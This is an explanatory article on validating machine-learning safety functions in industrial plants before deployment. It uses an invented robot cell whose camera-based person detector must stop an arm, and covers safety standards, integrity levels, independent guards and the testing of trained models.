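# Safety validation of industrial AI systems before deployment: tests, sign-off and permission to go live

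## What safety validation means and where AI sits in an industrial system

Safety validation means showing, with evidence, that a finished system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. Safety here means protection from physical harm, such as being crushed, burned or poisoned. Factories, refineries, power stations and railways have long validated the safety of relays, valves and hand-written software. More and more of their equipment now contains machine learning programs, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules an engineer wrote.

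ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a robot cell as a workspace that contains robots and keeps employees away from them, sometimes with devices that sense a person coming in and stop the robot. In an invented example, an arm stacks heavy metal castings on pallets behind a fence, and a conveyor carries the full pallets out through the only opening. A camera looks down on the opening, and a trained model, the detector, examines its pictures. The detector is meant to recognise a person and stop the arm before that person comes within reach. The usual safety device, a curtain of light beams, stops the arm when anything breaks a beam, including a pallet. The factory wants the camera because it can let pallets out and still stop the arm for people.

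The detector has to work in untidy surroundings. The light from the roof windows changes through the day, the castings shed dust, and workers wear clothes of several colours. Some workers crouch to free a jammed pallet and are half hidden behind it. The arm cannot sense contact, so if the detector misses someone, the arm keeps moving at full speed with a casting in its grip and could crush the person's hand or kill them.

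### Hazard, risk and the safety function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, such as a moving robot arm. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity, so the same arm poses a high risk beside a busy walkway and a low one in a locked room. Outside safety engineering, "risk" is used more loosely. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, cites a competing ISO definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would also cover a late delivery.

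Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must first design out hazards or minimise the risks, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and finally tell users about whatever is left. This residual risk never reaches zero. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting, which differs, for example, between a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military use.

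A safety function prevents or reduces a specific danger. In the cell, the function is "if a person enters, stop the arm", and it includes the whole chain from the camera through the model and controller to the brakes. Each time the function is needed is called a demand. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades the reliability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels, or SILs. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), by the 61508 Association, a British industry group, treats the levels as orders of magnitude. A SIL 1 function cuts the risk at least tenfold, SIL 2 a hundredfold and SIL 3 a thousandfold, and SIL 4 is stricter still. The Association doubts that anyone can be more exact than that, given the uncertainty in the data.

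A pressure vessel shows how the grade is set. Suppose its ordinary controls let the pressure run dangerously high once a year, and the owner can tolerate one rupture in a hundred years. An automatic trip must then make ruptures a hundred times less frequent, which means SIL 2. If the owner adds a relief valve that works nine times in ten, the trip only has to provide a tenfold reduction. If the valve is later removed, a trip designed for that tenfold reduction is no longer good enough, even though the trip itself hasn't changed. The robot cell differs because people come to the opening many times a shift. For a safety function used that often, the grade limits how often it may fail over time rather than how often it may fail when called on.

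All of this goes into the safety requirements specification, the document that states what each safety function must do and how reliably. For the detector, it would specify the sensor, the logic, the time allowed for the stop, the target SIL, the safe state (arm still, brakes on), the rules for bypass and reset, and the response to a fault. The 61508 Association reports that assessors commonly find these documents incomplete, and that the true demand rate and the required speed of response are among the usual gaps. According to the same guidance, specification errors caused almost half of past serious incidents.

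### Verification, commissioning, validation, assessment

Verification confirms that each piece of work meets its requirements, such as when a colleague checks a wiring drawing or a programmer tests a module. Validation covers the completed system. Commissioning is the separate job of making the system work.

Walking through the opening to see whether the arm stops is part of commissioning the detector. To validate it, engineers test it against every line of the specification. They time the stop with the heaviest casting at top speed, unplug the camera, and check that the arm stays still until someone deliberately resets it. The 61508 Association says it is "regrettably very common" for project teams to mistake successful commissioning for validation. Commissioning tests can count towards validation if the team planned them against the specification. The records must also show exactly which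 version and serial number each test covered, including the model version for the detector.

In a functional safety assessment, independent assessors judge from the evidence whether the system achieves the required safety. Unlike validation, the assessment also examines whether the requirements were right. If the specification allows the arm too long to stop, a detector that meets the specification passes validation but should fail the assessment.

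"Validation" has different meanings in different fields. The IET sums it up as "have we built the right thing?", which covers more than whether a system conforms to a written specification. Machine learning developers use "validation set" to mean images held back for tuning a model. A robot cell's detector can therefore perform well on its validation set before anyone has validated the cell.

### The parties, and three moments they confuse

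The model developer trains the detector. An integrator, or machine builder, combines the arm, fence, conveyor and camera into a cell. The plant owner runs the cell and employs the people who walk past it. An independent assessor judges the evidence, and regulators enforce product and workplace law.

European law places most product duties on the "manufacturer", a term with a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Many firms may contribute to a line of machines, but one of them must take responsibility for the whole line, according to the European Commission's 2024 guide to the older Machinery Directive. That firm may be a supplier of one of the units, a contractor or the user. The maker of a robot arm usually doesn't have this role, because ISO's robot standards (2025) treat a robot on its own as partly completed machinery. The integrator normally takes it on, and a factory that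 assembles a cell for its own use becomes the manufacturer itself.

A model developer's legal duties depend on how it sells the model. Under the Machinery Regulation, software counts as a safety component when a firm markets it separately to perform a safety function, and that firm then has a manufacturer's duties of its own. If an integrator buys the model to build into its own system, the integrator is responsible for it. Under the Commission's guide, a manufacturer should have enough control over its suppliers, and enough information from them, to meet its obligations. That will be hard when a developer does not share its training data.

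The owner depends on the integrator's paperwork. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article on the revised robot standard, tells owners to expect a handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and its limits.

The parties also need to agree on when a cell is placed on the market and when it is put into service. *Placing on the market* is the first supply of a product for distribution or use in the Union. When an outside builder constructs a cell on the customer's premises, this happens once the builder finishes the work and hands the cell over. *Putting into service* is the first use for the intended purpose. A factory that builds its own cell never places it on the market, but must still comply before putting it into service.

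The danger begins before either of these, when the arm first moves under power during commissioning, with fitters close by and the detector still unproven. The European Commission accepts a short, limited period of testing under the manufacturer's full control as part of manufacture, so it does not yet count as putting into service. The manufacturer may not use this period for production, and the law protecting workers who use equipment applies in full from the start. In process plants, the standard IEC 61511 requires assessment before the hazard is present, whatever the date on the sales contract.

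The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, but the official explanation of how it applies to AI is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released only four chapters of a new official guide, and its editors had not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

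### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers call the computers and controllers that run physical equipment operational technology. They commonly sort them into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from sensors on the machine up to the company's office network. Joint guidance published in December 2025 by the American and Australian government cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from several other countries maps current and potential uses of AI to these levels.

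| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory systems | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
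| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow, threat detection, analysis of plant data; AI agents and large language models |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies want to keep this division for safety decisions, which they say language models "almost certainly should not" make because they can invent plausible but false information. The robot-cell detector belongs at the lowest levels because its camera is a field device and its model runs beside the controller that stops the arm.

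An AI system at a higher level can still cause harm. For example, an optimiser at level 3 might recommend running a reactor hotter to save time. It performs no safety function, and a conventional trip still protects the reactor. But the IET warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on a safety system, and each demand is another chance for the safety system to fail. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands allows one accident a century if the reactor needs it once a year, but one a decade if the reactor needs it ten times a year. How much validation each kind of use needs therefore depends on more than its level.

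### Why a trained model strains the usual method

Engineers develop conventional safety software from its specification. They turn each requirement into a piece of design and each piece of design into code, and a reviewer can trace the links in both directions. The IET notes that, under functional safety standards, testing alone is not enough to prove a complex computer system safe. The standards also require analysis at every stage.

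A neural network such as the detector is instead produced by a training algorithm, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce a "loss function", a score of the model's mistakes on example pictures. Nobody writes down what a person looks like. The National Academies argue that the data are in effect the specification, which "will always be incomplete" because no one can collect every possible picture. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that a picture between two training pictures should get an answer between theirs. This assumption sometimes fails. In one well-known demonstration, a change too small for the eye to see led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich.

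Incomplete specifications predate AI. The IET gives the example of the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which doesn't account for a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through. In conventional software, engineers can trace the bad behaviour back to the rule and fix it, but with a trained model they may struggle even to say which case was missing.

An AI vision system is hard to specify below the top-level requirement. "Stop the arm before a person can reach it" is a sound requirement for any technology, and engineers can test the complete cell against it. The next level of the specification would have to define formally which patterns of pixels count as a person, and nobody knows how to do that. Mathematical proofs of a network's robustness cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore relies on testing,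 which the standards consider insufficient by itself.

Testing can reveal many kinds of fault. The National Academies list gaps in the training pictures, a bias towards common cases, mistakes in the human labelling, and false clues, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The detector could have any of these faults. Its training pictures may show thousands of people standing and very few crouching, or it may have learned to recognise people by their yellow vests. Conditions can also change after start-up, for instance when the factory changes its work clothes.

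The National Academies illustrate the gap by comparing a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition test, with failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. They call 5 per cent excellent for ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per picture, while the second normally counts failures per hour. A detector also has more than one chance to spot a person, since it sees them in many successive frames. But those frames resemble one another, so a model that misses a crouching worker in one frame may well miss them in the next fifty.

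The usual defence against faults also fails to catch such a miss. Under the Machinery Regulation, a protective device must keep people from reaching moving parts, and the machine must stop if any of the device's components fails. A dead camera is easy to handle this way. But when the detector overlooks the crouching worker, no component has failed, so a self-test that looks only for broken parts finds nothing wrong and the arm keeps moving. Car makers have a separate standard for such dangers, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities.

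## Deciding how much validation an AI function needs

Engineers decide how much evidence an AI function needs by working out who could get hurt if it went wrong and what else would protect them. A detector that is the only thing protecting a worker from a moving robot arm needs far more evidence than a program that predicts when a conveyor's bearings will wear out, even if both use the same kind of neural network.

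### From the hazard to the amount of proof

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508's first part, sets the order of work. Engineers define the equipment and its boundaries, analyse the hazards and set overall safety requirements. They then divide these requirements between electronic safety systems and other measures, such as fences and relief valves, and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). They plan the validation next, before anyone writes the detailed specification or builds the system, which makes it harder to tailor the tests to the finished product.

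The fence around the robot cell removes most of the crushing hazard, but people can still reach the arm through the opening. If the analysis calls for SIL 2 there, IEC 61508 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours for a function in frequent use. If people enter the cell 40 times in each 24-hour day, they enter about 1.7 million times in a million hours, and the arm may fail to stop for no more than one of those entries. A detector that missed one person in a thousand would leave somebody beside a moving arm about every 25 days.

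The draft standard that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment also sets a lower limit by excluding electronic systems that need less than SIL 1. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, doubts that such systems should escape scrutiny. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he describes developers who "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves nicely. He would ask them how they manage requirements and versions, and would want solid proof that the concept is valid.

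Accident records suggest that the early steps deserve the most care. The UK Health and Safety Executive, in *Out of Control* (2003), traced 34 control-system incidents to their primary causes. Fifteen, or 44 per cent, came from a wrong or incomplete specification. Changes after commissioning caused seven, design and implementation five, operation and maintenance five, and installation and commissioning two. The sample is small and predates modern machine learning. More testing would not necessarily have caught the specification errors, because engineers test against the same specification. For example, a team that forgets that people may crawl under a jammed pallet will probably not collect pictures of this or test for it.

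### Usage levels and technology classes

The SIL says how rarely a function may fail, but not what kind of evidence could show this for a trained model. The main guide on that point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. It covers three uses of AI:

- AI can work inside a safety function, as the detector does when it stops the arm.
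- Conventional safety functions can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as when an ordinary trip shuts down a reactor whose temperature an AI program sets.
- Engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function, which may contain no AI once it is running.

The report then sorts applications into six usage levels. The robot-cell examples here are illustrations.

| Usage level | The AI's role | Example in the robot cell |
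|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The detector decides when to stop the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions for it | A model warns that the camera lens is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | An AI tool helps develop a display that shows technicians the state of the brakes |
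| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner moves the arm in ways that trigger more stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model counts pallets on a separate computer |

A second scale, the technology class, describes how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In class I, which can include a simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand, existing functional safety standards are enough. In class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. In class III, there are no known methods to cover the rest. One product can span several classes. The software libraries that run the detector's network may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to class II or III.

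| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards plus further requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must also finish learning before it enters service, so a detector that stops the arm may not retrain itself on each day's pictures. Only AI at level D may keep learning while it runs.

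To place the detector in class II, its developer has to specify which properties matter and how to demonstrate them. TR 5469 divides this work into collecting the data, training the model and running it. For instance, the pictures should include half-hidden people in all lighting conditions, the trained model should not depend on yellow vests to detect people, and the running system should respond within the time allowed for the stop. Engineers choose methods and acceptance criteria for each property, then combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. Much of the evidence for this argument comes from tests of the model.

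The scheme does not mention SILs, so a class II detector that needs SIL 1 falls in the same category as one that needs SIL 3. It also sets no threshold between classes II and III, so two competent assessors could classify the same network differently.

Using AI only in development doesn't avoid the problem either, because a tool's mistake can end up in the finished safety function. In its 2025 draft definitions, IEC distinguishes direct verification of a software tool's output, which uses no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on one. An engineer who reads AI-written stop logic line by line is verifying it directly, while one who runs it through an automatic checker also has to trust the checker.

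### The rules still in draft

For class II, TR 5469 calls for "an appropriate set of requirements" but does not impose one. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply those requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

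A plant cannot yet claim conformity with any part of TS 22440. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to the project's public record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. At the end of June, Reynolds & Moore (2026), a firm with a voting member in the working group, still described TS 22440 as a draft whose content might change.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final votes on Part 1, the general requirements, and Part 2, on hardware, closed on 13 November 2026, though the 2010 edition was still the published one. IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, on software, in June. The new Part 1 clarifies which AI falls within its scope, but it refers readers to outside guidance and will not supply the missing rules for AI. In BSI's draft, the standard covers class I by itself and class II only in combination with TS 22440. If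 that wording survives, the new edition will depend on a specification that is still unfinished. A draft of Part 3 appeared to include class III as well, without the same condition, so the committees had at least one inconsistency to settle.

Until then, plants can apply the current IEC 61508 to conventional components and use TR 5469 as guidance for the rest. They can also use ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, which ISO offers as a reference for fields that have no guidance of their own. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that most of its technical content is useful well beyond cars. A factory would still have to do its own hazard analysis, since a robot cell has no traffic or driver. The most practical option is often to arrange the plant so that safety does not depend on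 the AI.

### The independent guard

An independent guard is a separate protective system, usually conventional, that keeps equipment safe whatever the AI does. One kind monitors for danger and, when it detects any, switches control to a simple back-up controller or cuts the power. Another kind keeps the AI's commands within set limits. For example, if an AI program is allowed to set a furnace's fuel valve anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent open, the guard would reduce a command of 90 per cent to 70.

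Equipment that responds slowly needs more than fixed limits on commands. A furnace stays hot after the valve closes, and a heavy arm keeps moving after the brakes come on, so the guard has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the arm moves at 2 metres a second, the guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 metres a second every second. The arm travels 0.4 metres before braking and 0.4 metres while braking, and stops after 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers almost a metre in that time. The guard must therefore act when they are about 1.8 metres apart, or earlier to allow for measurement errors.

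Control engineers extend this kind of calculation with barrier functions. These define an operating region that the equipment cannot leave as long as a conventional controller keeps its commands within certain bounds. TR 5469 notes that these regions are typically conservative, which reduces the plant's performance somewhat.

In return, the engineers have much less to prove. They must show that the guard measures distance correctly, acts at the right moment and stops the arm, rather than that a trained model responds safely to pictures nobody has listed. They can write these requirements down, and existing standards cover the parts. The AI drops to usage level C, or to D if it cannot affect the guard. At level C, they still have to check that the AI does not trigger the guard more often than the guard is designed for.

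Some monitors offer less protection than they appear to. One kind checks the detector's own confidence, but image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Another looks for images unlike the training data, but simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal the gaps in that data. A second neural network may miss the same things as the first. Developers can reduce this risk by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, but they would still need evidence that the two networks do not fail together.

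A human supervisor is not always a reliable safeguard. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

Even a true guard usually works by stopping something, so it needs a safe state to stop in. The arm has one if its gripper keeps hold of the casting when the power fails, but an aircraft in flight does not. A reactor that needs constant cooling would become more dangerous if a guard switched off its pumps. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the correct response.

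A guard that shares a sensor with the AI is not fully independent. If it uses the detector's camera, dust on the lens can make both fail at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and IEC has added requirements on such failures to the new Part 2.

Guards can also trip too often. Each unnecessary stop reduces production and gives staff a reason to bypass the guard. If the limits are very tight, the AI behaves just like the limiter, and the plant gains little from using AI.

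A guard protects only against what it can sense. A pressure trip, for example, will not react when an AI-chosen recipe produces a toxic by-product at normal pressure. The specification has to identify that hazard and provide some other protection, which is another reason to take the Health and Safety Executive's figures seriously.

### The robot cell with and without a laser scanner

If the factory installs no conventional device at the opening and the detector alone stops the arm, the usage level is A1 and the technology is class II at best. The integrator would have to show that the detector misses no more than about one entry in 1.7 million, even before allowing for failures in the brakes and wiring.

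The engineers could add a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the opening just above the floor, measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, and stops the arm when anything enters a marked zone. It doesn't have to recognise a crouching worker as a person, because it reacts to any solid object. The detector could still slow the arm when someone approaches, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it from full speed. This would put the detector at level C. The engineers would then validate the scanner and the brakes to SIL 2, and check that the detector cannot delay or override the scanner's signal.

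The scanner also stops the arm for pallets. If 60 pallets leave each day and each one stops the arm for 40 seconds, the factory loses 40 minutes of production a day. The factory bought the camera to avoid this loss.

The factory might then propose that the detector switch off the scanner whenever it recognises a pallet and no person. This puts the detector back at level A1 while the pallet is in the opening, because one wrong answer removes the protection. People enter to free jammed pallets, so their entries tend to coincide with a pallet being in the way. If half of the 40 daily entries happen then, the detector may miss only one in about 830,000, and many of those entries will involve crouching, half-hidden workers, who are the hardest to recognise. If people instead entered at random and pallets occupied the opening for a twentieth of the time, only two entries a day would depend on the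 detector, and it could miss one in about 83,000.

Before relying on the detector, the engineers should look for a conventional solution. They could leave the conveyor out of the scanner's zone and cover it with a tunnel just big enough for a loaded pallet. This works if the loads are low, but if the castings are stacked to chest height, a person could also get through the tunnel, and the case for the camera is stronger.

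### Whether AI belongs in a safety function at all

Many safety engineers would rather keep AI out of safety functions. Some international standards explicitly forbid it, according to TR 5469. A 2026 draft amendment on railway software, summarised in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, focuses on non-safety-critical software and on help for developers. Kindermann expects that anyone who had to defend using AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk.

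The objection is strongest for large language models, which joint guidance from American and Australian agencies warns against using for safety decisions. A language model accepts almost any text as input, so engineers would also struggle to define the conditions to test. It could still help them look for gaps in a specification, where people can check its suggestions before they affect the plant.

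A detector with one task, one fixed camera and one known scene is a more reasonable candidate. The argument for admitting it is that conventional sensors cannot detect some dangers. Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. He reports that some people think this is already true for applications simpler than self-driving cars. The original proposal for TS 22440, which BSI published, also makes the commercial argument that the gap in existing standards makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

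The life-saving argument depends on what would protect people without the AI. In the robot cell, the scanner can protect the workers if the factory accepts 40 minutes of lost production a day. Because the detector would save money there rather than lives, the factory has no good reason to accept weaker evidence for it.

A conventional sensor that stopped a reversing loader for every object might make the loader unusable in a busy yard, where people may currently have only the driver's mirrors to protect them. An AI camera that brakes for people could prevent deaths even if it misses some of them. The plant can install the camera at level C as an extra layer if it claims no risk reduction from it and the braking creates no new danger. If the plant later removes its separate walkways or raises its speed limit because the braking works well, the camera becomes the main protection and needs the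 evidence required at level A1.

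## Testing the trained model

Engineers can test a trained detection model by itself, before anyone connects it to a robot arm, by running it on recorded images and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. These tests put nobody at risk and are easy to repeat, so this is the best stage to discover that a model misses crouching workers. Engineers can only decide whether the model passes if somebody has first expressed the safety requirement in numbers.

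### From "stop when a person enters" to numbers

In the robot cell, the numbers come from comparing how long a person takes to reach the arm with how long the arm takes to stop. Suppose people enter the camera's view 2.4 metres from the edge of the arm's reach. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 1.5 seconds. The brakes need 0.4 seconds to stop the arm, and the computer and controller take another 0.1, so the detector has one second to detect the person. At ten pictures a second, that gives it ten pictures to work with.

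The model must recognise people anywhere in the 2.4-metre strip and finish each calculation on time. The SIL 2 limit allows it to miss a person in all ten pictures at most about once in 1.7 million entries.

The model must also leave the arm running when nobody is there. The camera takes 864,000 pictures a day. If a single positive detection stops the arm, one false alarm in 10,000 pictures would cause up to 86 stops a day. At 40 seconds each, these would halt production for nearly an hour, longer than the 40 minutes lost with the laser scanner. The engineers could require two positive pictures before a stop, which would remove many isolated false alarms but make a real person easier to miss.

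*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies similar steps to a car that must notice stop signs, to illustrate AMLAS, a University of York procedure for assuring the safety of machine learning components. The car must detect a sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames once it is within 80 metres, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A factory cannot simply reuse figures set for another application, because a 1 per cent false alarm rate in the robot cell would mean more than 8,000 false alarms a day.

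The York team then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects missed objects, false alarms and errors of position. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich call such scores unsuitable because they obscure safety-critical errors. Their objection is sound for the robot cell, because a new version of the detector could miss more people but still get a better score by drawing more accurate boxes around those it finds.

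### Pictures that cover the operating limits

The next step is to show that the pictures cover the conditions in which the detector will work. Kurzidem and colleagues, who built a person detector for a robot arm in a laboratory, listed these conditions under three headings: the environment, moving objects and the scenery. They set measurable limits where possible, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and a limb speed of 2 metres a second for people.

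Engineers can divide each condition into steps and count the pictures for every combination. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a road-sign reader with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A modest list for the robot cell might have five postures, six kinds of clothing, five lighting conditions, four degrees of obstruction and three levels of dust, or 1,800 combinations. With 100 pictures of each, the factory would need 180,000.

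Counting the pictures of each combination of conditions reveals gaps, such as a lack of crouching people in grey overalls at dusk. The count misses any condition that nobody listed, such as reflections from a wet floor. It also doesn't show whether all 100 pictures of one combination are of the same worker.

Besides completeness, the AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy and balance. Pictures taken at street level are not relevant to a camera on the ceiling. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels, the correct answers that people attach to the pictures. In one study of eye scans cited in AMLAS, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. For the detector, someone has to decide whether a hand sticking out from behind a pallet counts as a person. As a warning about balance, AMLAS describes a model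 for detecting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6 per cent from men.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommends similar counts in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, along with statistical tests of whether simple features, such as brightness, follow the expected distribution. It warns that checking such features may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. Experts usually have to judge completeness case by case.

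Some test pictures are too dangerous to take, such as one of a worker crouching beside a moving robot arm. Workers might instead pose with the power off, or engineers might darken or blur existing pictures. The York guidance requires engineers to show that any difference between simulated and real conditions does not matter for safety. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic pictures added where appropriate.

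### Keeping the test pictures apart

A detector that has memorised its training pictures will do well on them and badly on new ones, so developers keep some pictures back. Under AMLAS, they use development data to build the model and internal test data to compare versions. Once they consider a version fit for release, it is tested on verification data that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

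Data leakage occurs when information from the test pictures reaches the training process, making the results look better than they should. This happens easily with film. Suppose a worker crouches in front of the camera for ten seconds, which gives 100 nearly identical pictures. If a developer randomly assigns 80 to training and 20 to testing, the detector is tested on pictures almost the same as those it was trained on. It may find the worker in all 20 and still miss a different worker the next day. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets, but this would not prevent the leakage if each picture counts as a separate point. Keeping all pictures from the same worker, day or shift in one set works much better.

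Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures. On average, a version will miss ten people. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best-scoring version will typically miss about five, and the team may report a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. EASA warns that revising a model after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the team needs a new one.

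The two procedures differ on what the final test set should contain. EASA wants it to be complete and representative of real use. Paterson and colleagues say verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to contain too many difficult cases. A representative set gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but may include very few crouching people. A difficult set exposes more faults, but its average error rate does not reflect ordinary work. The factory could use both sets, or report a result for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs.

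### How an average hides the crouching worker

The invented results below come from a test on 10,000 pictures of people, in the proportions expected at the opening. The last two columns give the chance that the detector misses someone in all ten pictures taken as they approach the arm. One is calculated as if each picture were an independent chance to detect the person, and the other as if a person missed once were missed every time.

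| People in the picture | Pictures | Missed | Miss rate | Missed ten times, independent errors | Missed ten times, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | Practically never | 1 in 500 |
| Carrying a box | 800 | 32 | 4% | 1 in 95 trillion | 1 in 25 |
| Crouching | 200 | 50 | 25% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 100 |

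A seller could truthfully advertise 99 per cent detection, although the detector misses a quarter of crouching people. If its errors were independent, the detector as a whole would still comfortably meet the limit of one miss in 1.7 million entries. But if the errors repeated, then at 40 entries a day it would let someone reach a moving arm every two and a half days.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of crouching poses look so unlike the training pictures that the detector never recognises them, while it misses the others one time in 16. The miss rate for crouching people is still 25 per cent, but one crouching worker in five goes undetected in all ten pictures and would still go undetected in a hundred.

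To find out which case applies, engineers have to test the detector on complete films of people entering and measure how long each run of misses lasts. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting such runs in service too. For example, five consecutive misses might signal that the safety argument no longer holds. This count requires another way of detecting people, such as a laser scanner, because the detector cannot report the people it misses.

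### A measured case from the laboratory

The Fraunhofer detector shows how much depends on the assumption of independence. The team mounted three cameras on the ceiling around a robot arm, which had to stop for people but not for automated vehicles. The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, and the neural network missed 1,897 of them, about 25 per cent. The team deliberately included difficult cases, so this figure does not predict the miss rate on an ordinary shift.

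Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous cases into three groups: people who were partly or fully hidden, for instance behind a box they were carrying; people in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe; and people who looked unusual, such as someone in a fire protection suit. They trace the last two weaknesses to common training sets, which mostly show people standing or walking and offer little variety in clothing.

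The target was Performance Level b, a grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 that the team interpreted as less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The network fell far short of this on single frames, so the team calculated the chance of it missing a person in nine consecutive frames. With a miss rate of 25 per cent per frame, multiplying the nine rates together gives about four in a million. This is below ten in a million, so nine frames appear to be enough.

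The researchers point out that this works only if the errors are independent, with no systematic weaknesses, but their own three groups are such weaknesses. For example, a person tying a shoe looks much the same in the ninth frame as in the first, so the model is likely to make the same error in both.

The calculation also compares the chance of missing a person on one entry, four in a million, with a limit that applies to an hour of operation. Even if errors were independent, the detector would meet the limit at two entries an hour and exceed it at three. And since the team chose nine frames after seeing the test result, a new test would have to confirm the choice.

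As a fallback, the team added conventional software that detects movement. It can catch a strangely dressed person whom the network misses, but both could miss a worker who crouches without moving. In the invented cell, every pallet on the conveyor would also trigger the software. The researchers left evaluating their remedies to another round of development.

### Disturbed and unfamiliar pictures

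A vision model also needs to be tested on poor images, because cameras get dirty and lamps fail. EASA distinguishes stability tests from robustness tests. Stability tests use small disturbances that occur in normal service, such as sensor noise. Robustness tests use adverse conditions, rare cases at the edge of the operating limits, inputs outside those limits, and inputs designed to fool the model.

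For the detector, engineers can darken or blur the test pictures step by step until the miss rate exceeds the limit. They then have to express that level of darkening or blur in terms a maintenance team can use, such as how many days of dust have built up on the lens. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical stop-sign reader that falls below its required score when simulated fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. The engineers must then show that real fog on the car's routes stays below that level.

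Sensor faults need separate tests. A frozen camera is more dangerous than a dead one because it may keep sending a clear picture of an empty opening. Training can't make the detector find a person who isn't in the picture, but a conventional counter that changes with every new picture can reveal the fault.

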